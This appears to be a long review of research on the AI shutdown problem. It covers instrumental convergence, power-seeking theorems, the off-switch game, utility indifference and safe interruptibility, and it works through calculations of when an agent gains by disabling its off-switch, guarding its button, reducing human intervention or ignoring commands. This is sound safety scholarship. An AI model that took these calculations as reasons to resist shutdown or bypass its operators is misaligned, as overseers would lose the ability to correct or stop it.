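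In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the idea more general. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of his examples, since an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, even an agent that does not value survival for its own sake would care about it "to some degree" as a means.

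Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we would not say they have a drive to do it. He also noted that software can copy itself, so an agent may not need to preserve any particular machine as long as something with the same goal keeps running. Such an agent might let an operator halt one computer, but that would do little to stop it.

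Omohundro (2016) writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. Most of the serious disagreement is about how often the premises hold and how strong a reason they give the agent to resist shutdown.

### When interfering pays

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and no coffee is worth 0. The robot expects a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It could rule this out at a cost of 0.02, perhaps in lost time. Its expected utility is then

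leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

interfere: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

so it does better by interfering. If p is the chance of a shutdown, V the value of the task and c the cost of preventing the shutdown, interfering pays when

p × V > c

Here 0.10 is five times the cost. But fairly small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Leave the switch alone | Interfere |
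|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Interfering costs 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The chance of a shutdown is only 1 per cent | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Interfering fails 1 time in 10, and the operator then switches the robot off for certain | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| If somebody stops the robot, a second robot delivers the coffee 9 times in 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The robot's operators can bring about most of these changes by making the switch harder to tamper with, watching it more closely, or keeping a spare robot. The robot's goal also matters. Russell wrote that machines would preserve themselves given "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer stresses the qualifier because an agent whose goal was to be off would press the switch itself. Conitzer proposes building on this exception, which is one of several designs meant to remove the incentive to resist shutdown.

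Long tasks make the argument stronger. A coffee trip takes minutes, but suppose an agent has a project that needs a year of uninterrupted work, and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each day. Its chance of finishing is

0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026

or less than 3 per cent. If the project is worth 1, removing the risk of shutdown is worth about 0.97, so the agent would accept a very high cost to do it. This may be why the argument worries people more about future systems with long-term goals than about robots that run errands.

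### What most reward functions favour

Omohundro and Bostrom both claimed that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown, but neither counted those goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to count them and proved a theorem about the count. They model the world as a finite set of states, and the agent moves between states by choosing actions. A goal is represented by a reward function, which gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning the agent can never leave it.

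Take a toy case with four end states: Off, A, B and C. The agent can go to any one of them and then stays there forever. If it maximises its average reward over the long run, only the end state matters, so shutting down is the best choice only if Off has the highest number. If somebody draws the four numbers independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so

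chance that shutting down is best = 1/4

chance that staying on is best = 3/4

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and reach one of three other end states. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is the best choice under three in four reward functions, although nobody has built in any preference about it. With 99 other end states, the share would be 99 per cent.

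The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the highest number in 6 of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. When they say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first option as favour the second.

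The proof takes a reward function that makes Off the best state and swaps its values for Off and A, which gives a reward function that makes A the best. Each reward function that makes shutting down best therefore has its own partner that makes staying on best, so the first group can never outnumber the second. In the toy case, swapping Off with B or C gives further partners, so the majority is three to one. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more such swaps always make the tendency stronger.

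In its general form, the theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If swapping states can turn the smaller set into part of the larger one, and the two do not overlap with the remaining outcomes, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Turner and colleagues apply a version of this to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, moving left takes the player into a ghost and leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away from the ghost, even though most of them do not resemble the game's real scoring.

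The theorem depends on several assumptions, including that the agent looks far ahead. Suppose that in the toy case, staying on first takes the agent into a hallway, from which it can go on to A, B or C. An agent that cares only about the next step compares Off with the hallway. Each is equally likely to have the higher number, so there is no longer a majority for staying on.

The argument also requires the options to be symmetrical, which depends partly on how they are described. If the model distinguishes three ways of being off, say with the lights on, with the lights off and with the door open, there are as many off states as on states, and the odds are even again. Treating shutdown as one state and everything else as many is reasonable if the agent cares about what it does while running, but less so if it cares about the condition in which it leaves the room.

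Counting "most" reward functions also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose a reward function on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that choosing one without bad incentives may still be hard. The theorem supports a modest version of that reply. A designer who gives no thought to shutdown will probably write a reward function that favours avoiding it, but a designer who looks can still find the 6 assignments out of 24 that favour Off.

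Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem describes optimal policies, and training rarely produces one for a complicated task. It may not even produce a system that pursues its reward. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) points out that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to close part of this gap in 2023. According to Clark, they argued that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they had to assume that training gives the agent a goal.

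Some trained systems behave in line with the theorem. Conitzer describes a study of agents that learned by seeking novelty in video games. They avoided dying even though death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar. This is a narrow example, and the agents had no notion of a human operator. The theorem is a good reason to check trained systems for shutdown avoidance, but it cannot be used to predict how often it will be found.

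### If nobody knows what the agent wants

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks that the general claim is mostly false. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes we know nothing about her desires. He represents those desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out. The numbers are independent of each other and spread symmetrically around the same average, so no outcome starts with an advantage. In any one-off choice between two acts, such as shutting down now or continuing to run, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

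This is consistent with the three-in-four result because the two calculations describe different choices. In the toy case, the advantage of staying on comes entirely from being able to pick the best of A, B and C later. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once she takes one. With four prizes, all else being equal, the chance that she likes the first one best is 1 in 4, so she will probably wait.

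But Gallow denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. In the coffee example, staying on also keeps options open, but in other cases keeping options open can mean risking death.

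Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too long and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants to bring somebody milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources. Time spent on the off-switch would also delay the milk, so it is worthwhile only if a shutdown is likely enough to justify the delay, which is the condition p × V > c again. Many people expect c to be small for a superintelligent agent, but Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about its desires.

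His remaining objection is that rewards in the toy case depend only on where the agent ends up, whereas a real agent might also care about how it gets there. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi, for example, might not want to take time off to deal with its operators. Once desires can cover the acts themselves, then for each act, some possible desires favour it over all the others. Gallow calculates that with four options, each has at least a 12.5 per cent chance of being Sia's choice.

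Gallow's argument is convincing against the claim that we can know, without any information about an agent's goals, that it will probably resist shutdown. It is much weaker against Russell's example. We know what the coffee robot wants because somebody sent it for coffee, and its desires are not independent because it values every outcome in which the coffee arrives. Gallow mentions that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something random, but sets the point aside to test Bostrom's thesis.

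He also agrees with Bostrom that an agent may tend to preserve its desires. If Sia's desires are random, she is more likely than not to keep them in many simple decisions, because a future self with different desires would make choices that her present self likes less. She may therefore be unlikely to let people shut her down to change what she wants. This case is important because engineers who halt a faulty AI model usually intend to correct it. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

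### When an override costs the agent something, and when it helps

Clark, of Eastern University in Pennsylvania, avoids the question of random goals by starting from a single goal. Let X be how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the chance that people do, and L the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect

X − v × L

For the coffee robot, this is 1 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.90. As long as L is positive, a higher chance of intervention lowers the result, whatever the goal is. Clark calls the lost amount a discount. The calculation does not depend on any assumption about the spread of possible goals, so that part of Gallow's criticism does not apply.

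For the argument to hold, the goal must require the agent to keep running. If the robot can order the coffee by phone and then switch itself off, a shutdown after the call doesn't interfere with its goal. The agent must also be what Clark calls settled, meaning that it doesn't expect to learn anything from human intervention or expect people to catch its mistakes.

Without that last condition, the sign can flip. One way is for the agent to be uncertain about its goal and to treat human intervention as evidence about it, which is the subject of the off-switch game. But Clark points out that an agent can be completely certain of its goal and still benefit from a switch. Suppose the coffee robot knows that it sometimes takes a wrong turn. The operator stops it on 10 trips in 100. On 6 of these the robot was about to get lost, and the operator turns it around so that the coffee arrives. On the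 other 4 the operator was mistaken, and the coffee never comes. Then

leave the switch alone: 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96

disable the switch at no cost: 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94

The robot does better with a working switch, even if disabling it carries no penalty. In this example, that holds when more than half of the stops are corrections. The robot's goal does not need to change, but the robot needs an accurate estimate of its own errors and a reasonably competent operator. The protection may weaken as the robot improves, because a robot that rarely gets lost has little need for corrections.

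For a settled agent, a positive discount still does not settle what it will do. Clark compares putting up with the risk to three other responses: becoming too useful to switch off, influencing people so that they intervene less, and removing their power to intervene. The net gain from an attempt is

q × Δ − c − r × (L′ − v × L)

where q is the chance that it succeeds, Δ the part of the discount it recovers, c its cost, r the chance that it provokes a shutdown that would not otherwise have happened, and L′ the loss in that case. Suppose an attempt by the coffee robot succeeds 9 times in 10, recovers the whole discount of 0.10 and costs 0.02, and that a provoked shutdown loses the whole task. If the chance of provoking one is 5 per cent, the gain is

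0.9 × 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.025

but at 8 per cent it is slightly negative. An agent that people rarely want to stop has even less reason to try, because it has little to gain and nearly everything to lose. Removing people altogether would also cost the agent the electricity, hardware and maintenance that they provide.

A benevolent goal may not remove the discount. An agent that cares about human welfare cannot serve its goal by getting rid of humanity, but it might still serve it by making human intervention less likely. Clark estimates very roughly that 20,000 people in AI laboratories and regulatory agencies, about 2.5 in every million people worldwide, have the power to override advanced AI. If the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, a loss of independence for those few barely affects the total. Clark limits this conclusion to some theories of welfare.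 It does not apply, for example, if everyone is worse off when the people overseeing AI lose their independence.

Clark also tested whether current AI models can work out the argument, which bears on the premise that the agent understands its situation. Clark gave eight models from different companies the premises in abstract form, with no story about robots or shutdown. The models concluded that possible intervention lowers the expected result in 76 of 79 answers, and that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective in 60. Six of the eight completed the whole derivation in most of their answers. But Clark had told them to assume that intervention has no corrective value, which is the most disputed premise. The test therefore shows that models can follow the argument, but gives no evidence that they are settled agents.

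Clark suspects that training normally produces settled agents, because current methods do not build in uncertainty about the goal. But Clark concedes that much of this training consists of people catching a model's errors, which could teach the model to expect useful corrections. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a tendency to accept correction could reinforce itself during training. The behaviour of current models varies too much to decide between these views, as shutdown tests also suggest.

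## The off-switch game

The coffee robot has a reason to prevent its shutdown because it takes its goal as given, so a person at the switch can only get in its way. Suppose instead that the robot's goal is to serve one person's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are. If she reaches for the switch, she gives the robot evidence about its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues, including Stuart Russell, turned this idea into a small mathematical game between a human and a robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They wanted, in part, to find out how hard it would be to carry out Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments.

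### Act, switch off or wait

The robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel room for its owner. Let U be the action's utility to her, positive if the action would leave her better off and negative if worse off. She knows U but cannot describe her preferences fully enough for the robot to work out U, so the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass its owner, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

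The robot's payoff is always the same as hers, U if the action takes place and 0 if it does not, and the robot gets nothing extra for staying on. Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The three choices are then worth

act at once: E[U]

switch itself off: 0

wait: E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over all the values the robot considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and max(U, 0) is the larger of U and 0.

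### Why waiting is never worse

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same holds for their averages, so waiting is worth at least as much as either of the other choices.

Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit when it is, and L the probability that it is bad times its average harm when it is. Acting at once has an expected value of G − L, and switching off has a value of zero. Waiting for the owner's decision has an expected value of G, because the owner stops the action if it is bad. Waiting is therefore better than acting by L and better than switching off by G, so its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of L and G. This advantage is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be good but could also be bad.

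Suppose the booking is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Then G = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and L = 0.1 × 20 = 2, so

act at once: 9 − 2 = 7

switch itself off: 0

wait: 9

The robot is 90 per cent sure that its plan is good, yet it still does better by leaving its off-switch enabled. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting for the human to decide, since acting immediately and waiting would both be worth 10.

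The result depends on why the shutdown happens. If lightning had a 10 per cent chance of disabling the robot regardless of its plan, leaving itself exposed would be worth only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better to protect itself. The owner also stops the robot 10 per cent of the time, but only when its plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem that learning something for free before a decision cannot make the decision worse on average.

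### When the human makes mistakes

People are not always rational in this sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Suppose the robot's owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. She then stops some good plans and lets some bad ones through, so waiting is worth

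9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7, the value of acting at once, only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. In general, as long as acting is better than switching off, the robot should wait only if e is less than L / (G + L). If the benefit stays at 10 and the harm at 20, the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the plan is bad | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Wait only if she errs less often than |
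|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | never worth more than acting |

The limit is the error rate at which a stop command would no longer change the robot's decision. Suppose the owner errs 5 per cent of the time and tells the robot to stop. If the robot began with a 10 per cent chance that the plan was bad, the command should raise that chance to 68 per cent. Going ahead would then be worth about −10, so the robot should obey. If it began at 1 per cent, the command raises the chance to only 16 per cent. Going ahead is still worth about +5, so the robot does better to ignore the command as a probable mistake.

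Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, relies on the first kind of case. He argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, especially if people can express how worried they are, so many agents would want to comply. In his view, anyone who expects resistance must assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. High stakes do help his argument, since even the robot that began at 1 per cent would obey if the possible harm were 500 instead of 20. But the robot would have to recognise that a harm of that size was possible, and its owner most needs to stop it when it has overlooked the harm.

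### Which mistakes matter

The original paper also considers a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, on average, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, as lightning would. The first is what it gains because her decisions depend on U.

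Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, argued that the normal distribution and this pattern of mistakes are usually unrealistic. They worked out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and found that it depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average utility if good and if bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. The basic result therefore holds without the special assumptions.

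Whether an overseer is worth consulting also depends on which kind of mistake she tends to make. In the hotel example, if the owner stops a good plan with probability a and lets a bad one through with probability b, waiting is worth 9 − 9a − 2b. This falls to 6.75 if she catches every bad plan but also stops a quarter of the good ones, so the robot should act without her. Good plans are nine times as common as bad ones here, so stopping a quarter of them loses more value than catching every bad plan saves. The robot should wait for an owner who never stops a good plan, even if she misses half of the bad ones, because waiting is then worth 8. Safety officers at a rocket range would probably still prefer the more cautious owner.

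### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a little human error can upset the result when a robot is already confident. In an example taken from Russell, a robot called Rob considers every value of a hotel booking between −10 and +90 equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice, the customer, has an expected value of 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. Her answer might be misleading because the line is noisy, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants.

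Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. A robot that follows the standard rules of rational choice should always welcome free information, but by deferring it also gives up the choice of what to do next. If Alice's answers mislead 2 per cent of the time, Rob loses nothing by hearing one, because it will book the room whatever she says. So even if a robot always asks for permission, its operator can't conclude that it would accept a refusal.

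Even an agent's willingness to listen depends on assumptions. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. It can also be rational for an agent to refuse information if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and no real machine can always do so, because correct updating is too hard to compute in general.

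Neth accepts that a robot should not obey somebody who is probably wrong, if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers did not have to describe human preferences correctly in advance. If the robot's willingness to stop depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also argues against dismissing such failures as rare, because some actions are irreversible, so one failure could be too many, and because misleading answers about what people want are common.

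### A robot with the wrong model

The off-switch game builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader framework in which a robot learns what a human wants by interacting with her. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake.

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of robots, a sign error in the code turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it chooses the risky action whatever the human tells it about which case they are in. It is uncertain about her preferences, as the game requires, but it does not allow for the possibility that the risky action is worth −50.

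The faulty robot causes the loss of 50 in 10% × 50% = 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose overall, whatever instructions she gives. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works only if the faulty robot cannot avoid receiving the command.

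The original theorem does not apply here because it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct, apart from ordinary uncertainty. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even when the rest contains serious errors. Rocket engineers keep the destruct system separate from guidance for much the same reason. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

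Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, reply that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly. They add that, as far as they know, the game's inventors never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to the inventors, who listed wrong models as a subject for later work. But people want an off-switch largely in case the designers have made a mistake, so Carey's objection still limits the game's value as a safety measure.

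### When the robot knows more

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player some private information. It finds that a robot working for a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking her, even if it has exactly the same goals as she does.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that suits only one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth

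| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human has to judge by the averages because she cannot see which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1.

The pair does better if the robot runs the code for 1.0 without asking, which is worth +1 on average, and asks only about the code for 2.0. When the robot asks, the human now knows which code it has. She agrees if her computer runs 2.0 and refuses if it does not, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75, even though the robot bypasses her half the time.

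Always waiting is again among the best policies if the robot can tell the human everything it knows, or if she already knows it. But improving communication or the human's knowledge only partly can make the robot wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot should always ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the robot should then run one kind of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the robot one extra message to send takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

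Since these policies give the human a higher payoff, it is not obvious that they are a problem. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, and that she might have preferred to make the decision herself. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Still, an advanced AI system would probably know far more than it could explain to its operators, so the conditions for full deference look hard to meet.

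### More than one decision

The original game ends after one move, so a robot that is switched off gives up no later actions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the other. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "not this, but stay on". If a rational human still chooses shutdown, the robot can conclude that nothing it could do would be worthwhile.

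Asking also takes time. If each question lowers the payoff by k, waiting in the hotel example is worth 9 − k, so the robot should ask only if k is below 2. If the chance of a bad plan is 1 per cent instead of 10, that threshold falls to 0.2. A well-designed robot will therefore sometimes act on an uncertain plan without permission. Freedman and Gleave hesitate to call this a failure, because nobody would want a household robot that asked before picking up every mug. They add that robots in their examples that disobey a shutdown command typically pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

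Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a further limit in their conclusion. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot can learn about U elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. Suppose the owner errs 5 per cent of the time, but the robot can judge the plan from her past bookings with an error rate of 1 per cent. Waiting for her is worth 9 − 11 × 0.05 = 8.45, and relying on the bookings is worth 9 − 11 × 0.01 = 8.89. Once the robot judges from the bookings that the plan is good, the chance that it is bad falls to about 0.1 per cent. Asking the owner would then be worthwhile only if she erred less than about 0.2 per cent of the time.

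AI researchers call the extreme case the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that has learned all it can about what people want has no uncertainty left for them to resolve, so it has no reason to defer. This may not matter if the robot has learned correctly, because it will do what they want anyway. But it could have the wrong model, as Carey's robot does. Freedman and Gleave describe a robot convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, it may conclude that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes.

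### Uncertainty and trust

In the game, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants and trusts her judgement, and it defers less as either its uncertainty or its trust declines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that if designers compensate by giving the robot more doubt than the evidence justifies, it becomes less useful to its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Designers also cannot make people more reliable. As robots improve, they will probably learn more about human preferences and notice more human mistakes, so this reason to accept a shutdown may be weakest in the most capable systems.

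The result also applies only to a robot that already tries to serve the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building one as a difficult open problem. Other designs, such as the one Nayebi (2025) proposes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, do not need the robot to be uncertain about human preferences.

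## Designing an agent that lets its shutdown button be pressed

A robot that defers to people only while it is unsure what they want may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Some researchers have therefore tried to build tolerance of shutdown into an agent's goals or training, so that it lasts even when the agent is confident. Each of the main designs falls short somewhere, several of them because an agent that has no reason to keep people away from its button usually has no reason to keep the button working either.

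### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It must also not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair any safety measure that breaks, or at least report the failure. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other systems.

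Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, so the four researchers used it as a small test case. They looked for a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, under which the agent (1) shuts down when somebody presses its button, (2) has no reason to prevent a press, (3) has no reason to cause one, (4) builds only systems that also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise does its normal work as well as it can. They did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real machine, but they thought that people who could not solve this toy problem were far from understanding correction in general.

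Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never has an incentive to tamper with its shutdown button. They rejected the idea of penalising the agent for tampering, because an agent that still gains from tampering has a reason to search for methods the penalty does not cover. They write that if a toaster burns the bread, nobody would fix it by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

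### Why the two values have to match

In their model the agent acts once, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Let normal work be worth 10 to the agent and shutting down 4, with an even chance of a press. If the agent can rule out a press at a cost of 1, its expected utility is

leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

guard the button: 10 − 1 = 9

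so it guards the button. Now reverse the values, so that work is worth 4 and shutting down 10:

leave the button alone: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

get somebody to press it: 10 − 1 = 9

An agent that wants to be shut down may be more dangerous than one that resists shutdown. If it cannot press the button itself, it might do harm on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing it.

As with the coffee robot, the agent does better by interfering when the change it makes to the chance of a press, multiplied by the difference between the two values, is greater than what it loses by interfering. Here it gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 and loses 1. If the two values are equal, interfering is never worthwhile, even when the agent loses almost nothing by it. The obvious fix is to add 6 to the value of shutting down, so that both futures are worth 10.

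### Utility indifference

A fixed bonus of 6 works only while normal work stays worth 10. If the agent has a stroke of luck and now expects 100 from its work, a shutdown worth 10 looks terrible again, and if its prospects collapse to 2, a shutdown looks attractive. Utility indifference therefore recalculates the bonus for each action the agent might take first:

bonus = expected value of normal work if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

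Stuart Armstrong, one of the four researchers, had suggested the idea earlier in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The article *utility indifference* on the forum LessWrong calls his report the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility, though not a successful one.

The bonus makes each first action worth the same to the agent whether or not someone then presses the button. Guarding the button is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 10, so the agent leaves it alone. Once someone presses it, the agent can no longer change the bonus, and shutting down is its best remaining option.

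The problem arises when the agent builds something. For example, it might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site. Making the machines obey a shutdown command takes a little extra time, which lowers the payoff by 0.01. If the machines ignore the command, a shutdown will be a disaster, worth −1,000 instead of 4.

| | Normal work | Shutdown without the bonus | Bonus | Shutdown with the bonus |
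|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the command | 9.99 | 4 | 5.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The bonus fully compensates the agent for the disaster, so it saves 0.01 by building machines that nobody can stop. The agent itself still shuts down on request, but the machines it built keep running. Soares and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to remove, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent to the button.

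The design has another flaw in how the agent deals with luck. Because the bonus depends on what happens if the button isn't pressed, the agent plans as if it won't be. Suppose a coin toss brings the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so normal work without a press would be worth 10, and the bonus would make a shutdown worth 10 too. The agent now expects 10 either way, so it builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. In a more serious setting, an agent like this might arrange for a shutdown after every disappointment, or try to make its operators less willing to shut it down after a success. A different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but nobody had worked one out in 2015.

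Even "shutdown" is hard to define for a capable agent. If the agent on the construction site lets go of every machine at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has half built, parts of the agent must keep running for days. Factory engineers face a smaller version of this problem with magnetic chucks, which may have to keep their grip during an emergency stop. But the engineers know in advance what the machine will be holding.

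It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its button working. Making no effort is clearly too little, but an agent that put protecting the button above all else might use up valuable resources checking it repeatedly. Later researchers have tried to do better. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that meets six requirements, including having obedient successors, as long as three conditions hold. This agent has an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that makes it shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a more demanding standard called shutdown instructability. Under it, an agent always shuts down on request, shutting down never does harm, and the agent makes sure that a request arrives whenever continuing to run would do more harm than good. An agent that met this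 standard would help its operators notice that something is wrong, which is the step they most often fail at. The same paper still describes corrigibility as an open problem.

### Learning from interruptions

A machine can learn to avoid its off-switch without reasoning about it at all. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Leaving out the time spent walking, the robot's rewards are

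sort boxes indoors: 0.6

carry boxes, if nobody interrupts: 1

carry boxes, with interruptions: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it brought in the boxes from outside. If it could disable the button, it might learn to do that instead.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up acting as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. MIRI, the Californian institute where most of the *Corrigibility* team worked, distinguishes this from utility indifference in a 2016 note, *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"*. Utility indifference is meant to stop an agent from resisting changes to its goals, while safe interruptibility concerns people overriding its everyday behaviour.

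The proofs treat an interruption as a temporary change in what the agent does, instead of as an event in its surroundings. Whether the agent learns from the interruption then depends on how its learning method values an action. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use slightly different rules:

Q-learning: reward + discounted value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + discounted value of the next action actually taken

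The robot's best action after going outside is to carry a box, so Q-learning values the trip at 1 (ignoring the discount), whatever happens when it rains. Sarsa values the trip at 0.5 because it learns from the action taken, which is a forced stop half the time. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible by having it learn from the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one people forced on it. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to do well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but this agent needs too much computation to run on any real computer.

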